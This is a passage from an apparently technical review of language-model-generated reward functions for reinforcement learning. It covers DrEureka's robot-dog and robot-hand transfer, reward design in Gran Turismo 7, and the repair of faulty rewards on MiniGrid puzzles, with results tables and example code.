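The table applies this to searches that use less training, assuming they find an equally good reward. The third row follows MLREF, whose training runs during the search are 15% as long as the final ones.

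| Search | Steps spent | Uses needed if the hand-written reward takes 2 million steps | Uses needed if it takes 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 full runs | 80 million | 80 | 20 |
| 40 full runs | 40 million | 40 | 10 |
| 81 short runs | 12.2 million | 13 | 4 |
| 4 full runs | 4 million | 4 | 1 |

If the designer of the hand-written reward trained 30 agents for 1 million steps each while tuning it, the 80-run search takes only 50 million more steps than the hand-tuning did and makes up the difference after 50 uses. The designer's working time may matter more than either figure.

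Real searches can be much larger than this example. On Bi-DexHands, Gao and colleagues trained on 512 programs per search, and their final training runs took 100 million steps each. If the search runs were equally long, each search used about 51 billion steps.

These studies mostly report how well agents perform after a fixed amount of training, so they rarely show how many training steps a better reward saves. They also retrain agents in the environment where the search found the reward, so they don't show whether the reward can be reused in other environments.

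## DrEureka: whether generated rewards survive the move to a real robot

A reward search usually scores its programs in the simulator that trained the policies, where motors don't overheat and joints don't break. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) extended Eureka so that its policies could run on real robots. They trained policies for a robot dog and a robot hand only in simulation, then tested them on the real robots.

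When people call such a method robust, they may mean any of three claims:

- The policy still works on the real robot, or on a different floor.
- The reward program can train a new policy in a different environment.
- The design procedure can produce a good reward for a new task.

Most of DrEureka's evidence concerns the policy.

### Why a high simulated score can mean a bad motion

Ma and colleagues point out that a simulated robot can often score higher by overexerting its motors or moving unnaturally. A search that keeps the highest-scoring reward program will therefore tend to discard programs that penalize such behaviour.

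Simulators also model contact and motors inaccurately. *Into My Arms* (2026) describes a robot trained for transfers from a bed to a wheelchair. The simulated wheelchair was fixed in place, so policies learned to push hard against it, which would have tipped over a real one. The simulated motors followed an ideal control law, and they diverged further from the real motors as the joints moved faster. The real robot also stops whenever a torque or position error exceeds its limit, so it may never finish a motion that scores well in simulation.

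Designers sometimes write a separate reward for hardware. For policies that would fly real drones, *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (2026) used a smoother reward that gives less incentive to correct small errors aggressively.

### Safety instructions in the prompt

DrEureka starts with the Eureka search but adds safety instructions to the task description. The basic task for the robot dog, a Unitree Go1, was to run forward at exactly 2 m/s. The added text stated that the policy would run on a real robot. The instructions were to keep changes between actions small, hold the torso level and about 0.34 m above the ground, and move the legs smoothly while staying away from the joint limits.

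The search produced these two programs, here in simplified form:

```python
def without_safety(speed, action_change, spin):
    return exp(-(speed - 2)**2 / 2) - 0.25 * action_change - 0.25 * spin

def with_safety(speed, height, tilt, action_change, limit_exceeded):
    if limit_exceeded:
        return 0
    return (exp(-abs(speed - 2)) * exp(-5 * abs(height - 0.34))
            * exp(-5 * tilt) * exp(-0.1 * action_change))
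```

Suppose the dog runs at 2 m/s with its torso 20 cm too low but does everything else perfectly. The first program gives it the full reward of 1, and the second gives it exp(−1) ≈ 0.37. Because the second program multiplies its terms, a fast run can't make up for a joint beyond its limit.

To test the effect of the instructions alone, the researchers compared policies trained without any variation in the simulated physics.

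| Prompt | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real dog |
|---|---|---|
| With safety instructions | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s |
| Without safety instructions | 1.83 m/s | 0 m/s |

With the reward program written without safety instructions, the simulated robot dog ran with three feet and a hip dragging on the ground, and the real one fell on its face at the starting line. That program included a general penalty for abrupt actions, stricter than the one in the program written with safety instructions, but it wasn't enough to prevent this.

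People specified much of the reward in the prompt. Every term in the second program corresponds to something they asked for, and they supplied the torso height. GPT-4 chose the formulas and weights and decided to multiply the terms.

### Finding workable physics

Domain randomization means varying friction, mass and other physical parameters during training so that the policy learns to work under a range of conditions. The real robot's conditions may fall outside the range if it is too narrow, and the policy may learn nothing useful if it is too wide.

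DrEureka first tests the policy from the reward search in altered simulations, changing one parameter at a time. For each parameter, it records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still meets a success criterion. This requires no training. GPT-4 then receives these ranges, chooses which parameters to vary and sets a range for each. It independently generates 16 such configurations, and the researchers train policies on each.

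| Parameter | Values searched | Range in which the policy worked | One of GPT-4's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Added mass (kg) | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Shift in centre of mass (m) | −10 to 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Motor strength (1 = normal) | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Change in gravity (m/s²) | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

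GPT-4 gave a reason for each choice, such as using small changes in gravity to imitate gentle slopes. The tests helped most with the centre of mass, where they cut the range by a factor of 100, but they ruled out nothing for friction. Testing one parameter at a time can miss bad combinations, since a robot dog that copes with a heavy load or with weak motors may not cope with both.

The next table shows the results of keeping DrEureka's reward for the dog but changing the physics used in training. The test track was 5 m long.

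| Physics during training | Real speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's choices within the tested ranges | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| The full tested ranges | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| Random choices within the tested ranges | 0.98 | 2.81 |
| Ranges that people had designed | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| No randomization | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| GPT-4's choices, given only the values searched | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4's choices, given no ranges | 0.09 | 0.31 |

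In each of the last two rows, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately triggered the cutoff that protects the motors. The researchers counted all 15 as 0 m/s, so an average of 0.09 m/s means the remaining policy ran at about 1.4 m/s and covered almost the whole track. GPT-4 can find workable physics settings without the tests, but it rarely does, and a bad choice is much worse than no randomization.

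Training on the full tested ranges also led to higher torques at the real robot dog's hips. Ma and colleagues attribute this mainly to the wide friction range, which forces the robot to overexert itself.

### Results against human-designed settings

DrEureka compares its method with published rewards and physics ranges designed by other robotics researchers. In the cube task, a 16-joint LEAP hand must turn a cube without seeing it.

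| Test on the real robot | Human-designed | DrEureka, average of 16 | DrEureka, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog: speed | 1.32 m/s | 1.66 m/s | 1.83 m/s |
| Dog: distance on a 5 m track | 4.17 m | 4.64 m | 5.00 m |
| Hand: rotation in 20 s | 0.52 turns | 0.74 turns | 1.49 turns |
| Hand: time before dropping the cube (20 s limit) | 20.0 s | 16.3 s | 20.0 s |

The average is the fairer comparison because the researchers could identify the best configuration only by trying all 16 on the robot. On average, the hand trained with DrEureka turned the cube further but dropped it sooner.

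On the robot dog, the generated reward worked about as well as the human one. With the human-designed physics ranges, the dog ran at 1.35 m/s using the generated reward and 1.32 m/s using the human reward. Most of DrEureka's speed advantage therefore seems to come from GPT-4's choice of physics ranges. The human-designed policy was also trained to follow commands for different speeds, while DrEureka's was trained only for 2 m/s.

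The researchers also tested the best DrEureka policy on artificial turf, on a pavement and with socks on the robot dog's feet. It matched or beat the human-designed policy in every case. They report that it was 34% faster and went 20% farther than the human-designed policy across the test surfaces.

The paper says that the best hand policy achieved "nearly 300% more" rotation, but the figures show nearly three times as much, or 190% more. The test also favours the generated reward, because it measures total rotation and the generated reward keeps rising at speeds where the human reward has levelled off. The human reward stops rising at 0.25 radians per second, a speed that would turn the cube by 5 radians (0.8 turns) in 20 seconds. At 1 radian per second, the generated reward gives 0.78, while the human reward gives 0.25.

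The human-written reward also penalizes torque and mechanical work. The generated one penalizes neither, and it has no term for smooth actions even though the prompt specified a smooth policy. The policy may therefore achieve some of the extra rotation by putting more strain on the hand. The paper reports torque measurements for the dog but not for the hand.

### Walking on a ball

To test the design procedure on a new task, Ma and colleagues had the robot dog balance on a yoga ball. This task had no human-designed settings for comparison. The simulator models the ball as rigid, but the real one is soft and bouncy.

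The robot dog stayed on the ball for an average of 15.4 seconds in the lab, on a horizontal leash that kept it in a safe area without holding it up. It lasted 10.7 seconds in simulation, where the physics varied more. In outdoor trials, with its speed limited, it stayed on for more than four minutes and coped with grass, kicks to the ball and the ball slowly deflating.

The reward program has two positive terms that hardly change while the dog is on the ball. Together they add roughly 3.4 points per step, and the program subtracts small penalties for large or abrupt actions. The reward is therefore close to the task metric, which counts the steps spent on the ball.

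People still prepared the task. They adapted a simulator from a project in which the robot dog dribbled a football, used a model of its motors already trained on recorded data, wrote the metric, and told GPT-4 what scale to use for any torque penalty. The result shows that the procedure can work on an unfamiliar task, but it is only one example.

### Reusing a reward program

DrEureka provides little evidence about reusing a reward program in a new environment. The robot dog's reward trained good policies under 16 sets of physics ranges, but the robot, simulator and task stayed the same. The program also reads the torso's exact speed and height from the simulator. The policy doesn't need these values to run on the robot, but training on the robot with the same reward would require measuring them.

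FLORA's box-opening reward is more direct evidence, since it trained new policies on a real arm after the setup changed.

Safety terms may be the easiest part of a reward to reuse. In experiments with real robots, *SLAC* (2025) used the same safety reward for every environment and task. The reward penalizes large actions, abrupt changes in action, collisions and excessive force. Adding a standard safety reward like this to a generated program would save people from repeating the safety instructions in every prompt. However, Ma and colleagues warn that the robot may become too cautious to do the task if the added terms are too large compared with the rest of the reward.

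A reward can also fail to distinguish success from failure in real data. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) used generated rewards to score recordings of a real robot that people had controlled remotely. Rewards that a language model wrote in one try scored a successful attempt above a failed one 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Rewards written with the paper's method, which guides the language model with a model of cause and effect, averaged 96.5%. The researchers didn't train policies for the real robot with either kind of reward.

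### Hardware tests in 2025 and 2026

*Text2Touch* gives the most detailed comparison of simulated and real results. Its rewards trained a four-fingered hand to rotate objects using only touch and joint positions, with the palm facing up or down. The tests used ten household objects and compared three generated rewards with a carefully tuned human-written one. In the table, time is how long an attempt lasted, up to 30 seconds.

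| Source of the reward | Rotations in simulation | Time in simulation | Rotations on the real hand | Time on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.92 | 27.2 s | 0.99 | 20.0 s |
| GPT-4o | 5.46 | 24.4 s | 1.18 | 20.7 s |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.48 | 24.1 s | 1.28 | 23.8 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.26 | 22.9 s | 1.37 | 25.1 s |

The order of the times is exactly reversed on the real hand. The researchers suggest that the generated rewards taught faster motions, which made the policies sensitive to small changes in contact. This sensitivity was a disadvantage with the simulator's rigid contacts, but the real sensors are soft and may detect changes early enough for the hand to adjust its grip.

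Part of the reversal may have a different cause. The simulated policies in the table received the object's exact position and speed, while the real hand ran copies trained to imitate them by touch. In simulations with unfamiliar objects, the DeepSeek copy already lasted longer than the copies from the other two generated rewards, though not as long as the copy from the human reward. Whatever the cause, a search that picked the reward with the most rotations in simulation would have missed the one that worked best on the real hand.

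In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) measured how smoothly a real robot dog moved. Their system searches for rewards using comments from a model that watches videos of each policy. They used it to train a Unitree Go2 to trot, a gait in which diagonally opposite legs move together. They then compared the result with the manufacturer's controller and a policy trained on a hand-written reward.

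In seven or eight trials per controller, ROOT's policy had the most regular rhythm of the three. It also moved the robot's joints less abruptly than the manufacturer's controller and had gentler foot contacts. The manufacturer's controller was better at landing diagonal legs at the same moment. The researchers did not measure torque or power, so the results don't show whether the motors worked less hard.

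People had also fixed part of the reward's structure through the prompt for this robot, which required terms for orientation, torso height, time in the air, the timing of foot contacts and the spacing of the feet. In training, friction varied from 0.3 to 1.2, a much narrower range than the one GPT-4 generated in DrEureka.

Nayak, Parameswaran and colleagues (2026), in *MimicAgent*, had less success with generated rewards. They ran Eureka on seven robot dog skills, five for a wheeled model, and wrote a task metric for each skill. When 57 people rated videos of the policies from 1 to 5, Eureka scored 3.5 points lower than MimicAgent on both front and side flips, though it did better on one spinning motion. Eureka's policies trained for 3,000 iterations and MimicAgent's for 10,000, but Nayak and colleagues argue that more training can't fix a reward that fails to describe the skill.

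MimicAgent has a language model write a rough reference motion instead of a reward. The robot then learns to follow that motion under a reward that people wrote once for all skills. This reward includes penalties for abrupt actions and exceeding joint and torque limits. On a real wheeled robot dog, each of five skills succeeded in at least 80% of trials. Nayak and colleagues note that Eureka's policies could not run on the robot as trained, so the two methods were not compared directly on hardware.

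Many policies trained with generated rewards are never tested on a real robot. *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), for example, tested its walking policies only in simulation. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in a simulator also passes on the robot. There is even less evidence about damage to the robot. DrEureka reports motor cutoffs and torque, and ROOT reports smoothness, but neither study followed a robot long enough to measure wear.

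## Gran Turismo 7: designing a reward when success has no formula

Eureka and DrEureka use a task metric that people write in advance to choose between reward programs, but nobody has a formula for good sportsmanship. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, searched for rewards without such a metric in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. (This is Michel Ma, not the Ma who led the work on Eureka.) They asked for an agent that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They kept the request vague to avoid hinting at what a good reward looks like.

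Gran Turismo 7 offers a demanding comparison because its GT Sophy agent has outraced top human players. Sophy comes from Sony AI, where most of the researchers work. Reinforcement learning experts and game designers refined its reward over time, and it now has eight terms. One term estimates which driver caused a collision and, if it was Sophy, subtracts the square of the difference in velocity.

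### The loop

Each run of the system has four rounds, and each round has six steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the task and a list of the variables that the game reports. It describes a set of reward terms in English, writes them as code and gives each a weight. It does this ten times independently.
2. A filter keeps the five programs with the highest trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures how well a reward's ranking of past drives matches earlier preferences.
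3. The learning algorithm behind GT Sophy trains one agent on each of the five programs.
4. A vision-language model, GPT-4.1, compares the agents in all ten possible pairs.
5. A Bradley-Terry model turns the ten results into a ranking.
6. A person comments on how the top agent drives. In the next round, GPT-4o receives these comments, the winning program and the value of each reward term during training.

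For each comparison, the vision-language model receives 15-second clips of both drives, covering the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever is shorter. It also gets the game's data for every frame. It describes each pair of clips, then a language model reads all the descriptions and picks a winner. The races last four laps, so a collision on the third lap can't affect the choice.

A Bradley-Terry model gives each agent a strength and assumes that agent i beats agent j with probability

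strength of i / (strength of i + strength of j).

Suppose agents A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1. A beats B with probability 4/(4+2) ≈ 0.67 and C with probability 4/(4+1) = 0.8, and B beats C with probability 2/(2+1) ≈ 0.67. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most likely. If A beats both others and B beats C, the ranking is A, B, C. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three get equal strengths. When every pair meets exactly once, as here, counting wins gives the same ranking. The model would matter more if some pairs met more often than others.

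### Results against GT Sophy

Ma and colleagues ran the full system and two reduced versions ten times each. One reduced version wrote and trained a single reward per round, in the style of Text2Reward, and kept the human comments. The other replaced the human comments with text from a language model.

The researchers still needed a metric to compare the final agents, so they scored each one by its finishing place in four-lap races. Each agent started last against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. If an agent spent more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five trained GT Sophy agents, the researchers scored it as if it had finished last.

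| | Full system | One reward per round | No human comments | GT Sophy | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid agents | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Better average place than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – | – |
| Best agent's average distance to the leading car | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m | 318 m | 549 m |

The human expert had played the series for over 25 years and regularly ranked in the top 5% of players.

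Each method had only ten runs, but the gap between 10 and 3 valid agents is very unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.003, Fisher's exact test). The gaps between 10 and 8 and between 3 and 1 could easily be chance. The evidence that human comments kept the agents within the rules is therefore stronger than the evidence that searching over several rewards helped.

Even the effect of human comments may be smaller than it looks. In the version without them, the language model was instructed to summarize the agent's driving without judging it. Human comments, which could include criticism such as "it hits other cars in the hairpins", were therefore compared with a neutral description. A language model allowed to criticize the driving might have done better.

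Ma and colleagues also asked for two driving styles that nobody had tried to train in the game: racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible. They judged the results by eye and found that one run was enough for each style.

### How well the model judges driving

To check the vision-language model's choices, ten people who knew the game watched pairs of agents from the search and picked the better one. Each person judged 20 to 30 pairs.

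| Judge | Agreement with the human judges |
|---|---|
| Another person | 79% |
| Model with video and game data | 74% |
| Model with game data only | 71% |
| Model with video only | 63% |

The paper treats 79%, the rate at which two people agreed, as an upper limit for the model. A perfect judge could exceed it, because two people can disagree when only one of them is wrong. If each person independently picked the better agent 88% of the time, they would agree with each other 79% of the time, and a perfect judge would agree with each of them 88% of the time. On the same assumption, the model is right about 82% of the time. Most of the model's accuracy comes from the game data, although the people judged from video alone.

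The filter was much less useful. The researchers pooled all 400 preferences from the ten runs and tested how well the coefficient predicted which of two rewards would train the preferred agent. It clearly beat guessing only when it had about 100 preferences to work from. A run collects ten per round, so the filter had none in the first round and only 30 in the last, and its choice of five programs was probably close to random. The test may also overstate the filter's accuracy, since the preferences it used for scoring were among those it had to predict.

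Training ten agents per round instead of five would produce 45 preferences per round, and more than 100 after three rounds, but it would double the amount of training, which the filter is meant to reduce. The filter makes more sense where a large set of preferences already exists.

### Familiar terms, uncertain weights

The language model mostly chose the same kinds of reward terms as the experts. All 200 programs the researchers analyzed rewarded progress and discouraged collisions and leaving the track. Of these programs, 91% penalized jerky driving and 59% included a term for clean overtaking.

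The programs differed mainly in their weights. When the researchers refitted each program's weights to match one that had beaten GT Sophy, the average correlation between the two rewards rose to nearly 1. This fits Zhou and Li's view that a reward's structure is easier to get right than its magnitudes.

Better weights weren't always enough. The researchers refitted the final programs from two weak runs in this way and trained new agents. One agent improved, while the other gained places but collided with other cars more often, even though its reward correlated almost perfectly with the good one. Rare events such as collisions can have little effect on a correlation and still matter a great deal in a race.

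Similarity to the experts' reward hardly predicted how well an agent raced (a correlation of −0.18 with finishing place). *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found much the same on robot tasks, where similarity to the benchmark's reward was almost unrelated to the score overall.

### The remaining human work and the training cost

| Part of the work | What people did for Gran Turismo 7 |
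|---|---|
| Describing the task | Wrote one vague sentence |
| Exposing state variables | Named and commented every variable for the cars and the track |
| Choosing events and structure | Defined "off the track" as any one tyre outside the racing area, and asked for few terms |
| Setting magnitudes | Nothing |
| Supplying a task metric | Nothing for the search, but chose limits on contact and time off the track for the final evaluation |
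| Watching behaviour and correcting | One of the researchers commented on the best agent after each round |

The system also took its learning algorithm and nearly all of its training settings from GT Sophy. A team starting on a new game would first have to build the interface and find workable settings. The researchers acknowledge that naming and commenting the variables took effort, but don't say how much.

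Training a GT Sophy agent takes 1,500 epochs of 6,000 training steps each, or about ten days on one A100 graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. During the search, each agent trains for only 300 epochs. From the second round on, agents also learn from the recorded experience of the previous round's best agent, which speeds up early learning. One search trains 20 agents for 6,000 epochs in total, four times as many as a full training run. At the same speed, the search takes about 40 days on one such set-up, or eight days on five. Training the final agent adds another ten days.

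The paper suggests that this can replace "countless hours of expert reward design". It doesn't report how many hours the experts worked or how much time was spent on comments, so we can't tell how much time this saves.

### Metrics that a language model writes

A language model can also write the missing metric. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* presents LEARN-Opt, which works from a plain-language description of the system and its goal. The model first reasons about what good behaviour would look like and proposes a measurement. It then writes code that computes this measurement from recorded data and ranks the trained agents by it. LEARN-Opt creates three independent analysers this way, and they choose the best reward program by majority vote.

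The researchers ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times on each of five simulated tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1 nano. They also ran a version of LEARN-Opt with human-written metrics. The table shows the average over all ten runs, using new agents trained with random seeds that the search had not used.

| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka | LEARN-Opt, own metrics | LEARN-Opt, human metrics |
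|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole: error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.59 | 6.88 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Four-legged "ant": speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid: speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 4.53 |
| Opening a cabinet: share of time open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Without human metrics, LEARN-Opt performed roughly as well as Eureka did with them, but neither matched the original rewards in an average run. Human metrics helped LEARN-Opt a lot on two tasks, barely on two others and not at all on balancing a pole.

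The best of the ten LEARN-Opt runs beat the original reward on four of the five tasks, so the researchers recommend running the system several times. But they used the human-written metrics to identify the best run, and someone without a metric would need another way to choose. The rewards also depended on the random seed used during the search. On the cabinet task, agents kept the drawer open 36% of the time on average with the original seed and 15% with new ones.

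These tasks are also an easy test, because speed, distance and angle are simple to measure. For the pole, the description even explains that "upright" means an angle of zero, which is almost the metric itself. LEARN-Opt has not yet been shown to write a metric for something like sportsmanship.

### People in place of the metric

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) originally relied on human judgment, although the Bird's-Eye comparison, in which it did well, used an automatic version. In the original, people watched pairs of clips, picked the better one and ticked boxes for what was good or needed work. GPT-4 used these comments to revise the programs.

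The choices determine each program's Elo rating, a measure borrowed from chess. Every program starts at 1500, and its rating changes after each comparison. If a program rated 1600 meets one rated 1400, its expected chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(−200/400)) ≈ 0.76. It gains 32 × 0.24 ≈ 8 points if it wins and loses 32 × 0.76 ≈ 24 if it doesn't. The expected chance follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with each program's strength equal to 10^(rating/400).

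The researchers tested the methods on three tasks: driving in a simulated town, making a humanoid run, and opening a door with a robot hand. A new group of judges then compared the best policies from each method.

| Source of the reward | Driving | Humanoid | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve with human judgments | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve with a written metric | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with human judgments | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
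| Eureka with a written metric | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

A human driver scored 1586. The two versions of REvolve differ by 46 to 72 points, so judges should prefer the one with human judgments in about 57% to 60% of pairs. That version also scored higher on the written metrics themselves. Some of its advantage may come from the comments rather than the choices, since the automatic version received only training statistics. The results cover two random seeds.

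Hazra and colleagues also tested whether the rewards could be reused by training new driving agents from scratch in two other simulated environments. In one with a different landscape but similar traffic, agents trained with REvolve's reward drove for an average of 1,146 of 1,500 steps, compared with 759 with Eureka's and 710 with the expert's. In the other, which had heavier traffic, the averages were 135, 99 and 71 of 1,000 steps, and none of the rewards produced a competent driver. The researchers suspect that the agents' vision sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars.

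Human selection takes much more labour than writing comments for the Gran Turismo system. Ten people each judged 20 pairs of clips in each of seven rounds, or 1,400 judgments in total. At 30 to 40 seconds per clip, that is about 27 hours of video if they watched the clips one after another. Agents also trained for about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors in each round of the driving task, so judges had to be available every few days for two weeks.

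### Is a metric easier to write than a reward?

Eureka assumes that people can define success more easily than they can write a reward. This is a reasonable assumption because a metric only has to rank finished behaviour, while a reward also has to guide an agent that can't yet do the task. In DoorKey, for example, success is easy to count, but agents rarely learned the task from the sparse reward.

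Ma and colleagues reply that a metric may be no simpler to design than a reward, because success can be too vague or complex to define. Hazra and colleagues go further and call Eureka's assumption a chicken-and-egg problem, arguing that anyone who could write a good metric could write a good reward as easily. DoorKey and Hazra and colleagues' own humanoid task are counterexamples to this stronger claim. The humanoid metric is just the average forward speed, or zero if the robot falls.

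Their driving task supports the weaker claim. The metric combines speed, distance from the route and collisions, and uses ten constants, as many as the expert's reward. It still has a serious flaw. In heavy traffic, REvolve's agent scored 0.68 although it lasted only 135 steps on average, while a human who completed all 1,000 scored 0.75. This is probably because the metric averages scores over the steps driven, so ending a drive early lowers the score only slightly.

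Lap time is an obvious metric for a car alone on the track. With opponents, finishing place seems the natural choice, but some of Ma and colleagues' agents gained places by taking illegal shortcuts. The researchers then added the limit on time off the track, correcting the metric after watching agents exploit it, just as designers do with rewards. They took the limits from GT Sophy, an existing racing agent. A new task wouldn't have an existing agent to supply them.

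The finished metric is nevertheless short, and a search like Eureka could have used it. The researchers did not test this, so their results don't show whether the vision-language model's choices work better or worse than those made with a metric people have already corrected.

Judging behaviour by eye avoids the need for a formula, but some failures can't be seen. Lee and colleagues' Reward Design Agent splits an instruction into subtasks and has a vision-language model score each one from video, which can distinguish pushing a package from throwing it. Sadikoglu and colleagues argue that gait and posture are easier to recognize than to encode, and people preferred their system's policies to those of competing methods in 51% to 63% of pairs. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, however, two people's ratings of task completion correlated strongly with the benchmark score for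 simple robot-arm tasks (0.78) but only weakly for assisting patients (0.36), where success can depend on how hard the robot presses. A vision-language model in the same study scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and nobody noticed until a person looked at them.

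## Grid tasks where generated rewards fail, and what repairs them

Nobody needs to watch videos to judge a DoorKey agent, because software can count how often it reaches the goal. Even so, the reward programs that language models write for such tasks often fail. Wang and colleagues studied these failures on 13 tasks, nine of them MiniGrid puzzles and four of them simulated robots. They compared five sources of reward, usually with ten training runs each:

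- the task's own reward, which is sparse in the puzzles
- a program that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in one attempt
- a program that the same model wrote and then revised up to three times
- a reward written by hand
- the task's own reward plus a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar states

Each run with a generated reward used a different program. All agents learned with PPO.

### How the programs fail

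The researchers read the generated programs and found two common faults and a rarer one. The functions below illustrate these faults. Each function returns a bonus that is added to DoorKey's own reward.

```python
def flooding(action):
    return 0.02 if action == 2 else 0     # 2 = move forward

def misread(action, info):
    bonus = 0.02 if action == 0 else 0    # meant as "up", but 0 = turn left
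    if info.get("has_key"):               # no such variable, so never true
        bonus += 0.2
    return bonus

def too_weak(event_text):
    return 0.001 if "picked up key" in event_text else 0
```

The first function copies a real program for the 8 × 8 grid that gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward move. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. In an example from *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022), the direct route takes 18 steps and earns 0.97. The bonus raises this to at most 0.97 + 18 × 0.02 = 1.33. If three quarters of its actions are forward moves, an agent that circles for the full 640 steps an episode allows collects 640 × 0.75 × 0.02 = 9.6. Discounting at 0.99 reduces the totals to about 1.15 for the direct route and 1.5 for circling, so circling still earns more.

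The second function has two interface errors. In MiniGrid, action 0 turns the agent, so a function that treats 0 as "up" rewards the agent for spinning on the spot. The function also looks up `has_key`, a variable the game doesn't report. Python's `get` doesn't raise an error when a variable is missing, so the agent never receives the 0.2 and nobody sees a warning. When the prompt listed every action and variable, no accepted program used an undocumented variable or an invalid action number. However, an automatic check for these errors can't tell whether a valid action number has the intended meaning.

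The third function gives too little reward to guide the agent. This fault was rare and is hard to distinguish from a training problem.

### The repair loop

Wang and colleagues handle a bad reward as a programmer would handle a bug. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The language model writes a program, and the system checks that it runs.
2. A new agent trains on the program for 500 episodes, which the researchers call a probe. If the success rate is at least 95%, the revisions stop.
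3. Otherwise, the model receives its program, the success rate, the average reward, any automatic warnings and a fixed list of common faults. It then writes a revised program.
4. After at most three probes, another new agent trains on the latest program for 3,000 episodes.

Two rules produce the warnings:

```python
def warning(mean_reward, success_rate):
    if mean_reward > 0.5 and success_rate < 0.2:
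        return "possible reward hacking"
    if mean_reward < 0.1 and success_rate < 0.1:
        return "shaping may be too weak"
```

A third rule looks for stalled progress, but it needs more than 1,000 episodes and so can't fire during a 500-episode probe.

The circling agent correctly triggers the first warning. An agent that earns 0.2 for the key and then wanders triggers neither, because its average reward falls between the two limits. The first warning can also flag progress as reward hacking. An agent that has learned to fetch the key and open the door, earning 0.3 for each, triggers it until the agent starts finding the goal.

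One published DoorKey run shows the loop at work.

| Program | Main features | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | One-time bonuses of 0.2 for the key and 0.25 for the door, plus 0.01 per step for holding the key | 29% in the probe |
| First revision | No payment for holding the key, but a bonus for getting farther right than before | 67% in the probe |
| Second revision | One-time bonuses of 0.5 and more rewards for exploring | 78% in the probe |
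| Third revision | No rewards for exploring, but a penalty for stagnating for 60 steps | 99% after full training |

In the first draft, an agent that kept the key without using it could earn 5 points in 500 steps, far more than the reward for reaching the goal. But under the published limits, no warning could have been triggered in this run, because both rules require a success rate below 20%. The model therefore had only its own code, the numbers and the fixed list to work from. The first revision matched the list's advice to avoid rewarding every step and to track progress by position. The third and last revision went into full training without a probe, so any problem with it would have gone unnoticed.

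### Where revision helped

The table shows average success rates over the last 100 training episodes. In UnlockPickup, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and pick up a box. In LavaGap, it has to cross a strip of lava through a gap. In the last two tasks, a simulated robot arm reaches for a target.

| Task | Own reward | One-shot | Revised | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 5 × 5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
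| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| Reacher | 65.0% | 77.0% | 73.7% | 75.4% |
| FetchReach | 6.5% | 7.5% | 12.8% | 8.0% |

Two more puzzles stayed below 1% whatever the reward. The curiosity bonus didn't help on the larger DoorKey grid at any of the three strengths the researchers tried.

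Revision helped most on the larger DoorKey grid and KeyCorridor, which both have clear intermediate steps that an agent rarely completes by chance. On DoorKey, the hand-written reward was still slightly better. On KeyCorridor, the hand-written reward did no better than a one-shot program, even though this was the smallest version on the Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* page, with a single row of rooms. Zhou and Li's hand-picked values failed on a version with three rows, so KeyCorridor seems to be a hard task to write a reward for.

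Agents trained without reward shaping did best on LavaGap and FourRooms, probably because they reach the goal by chance often enough to learn from it, and extra rewards mostly divert them from it. On LavaGap, the one-shot programs cut the success rate by 26 percentage points, and revising the programs recovered 16 of those points.

### What the controls leave

The revised programs had more training episodes and more attempts than the one-shot programs, and a prompt that listed common faults. Wang and colleagues tested each of these advantages separately.

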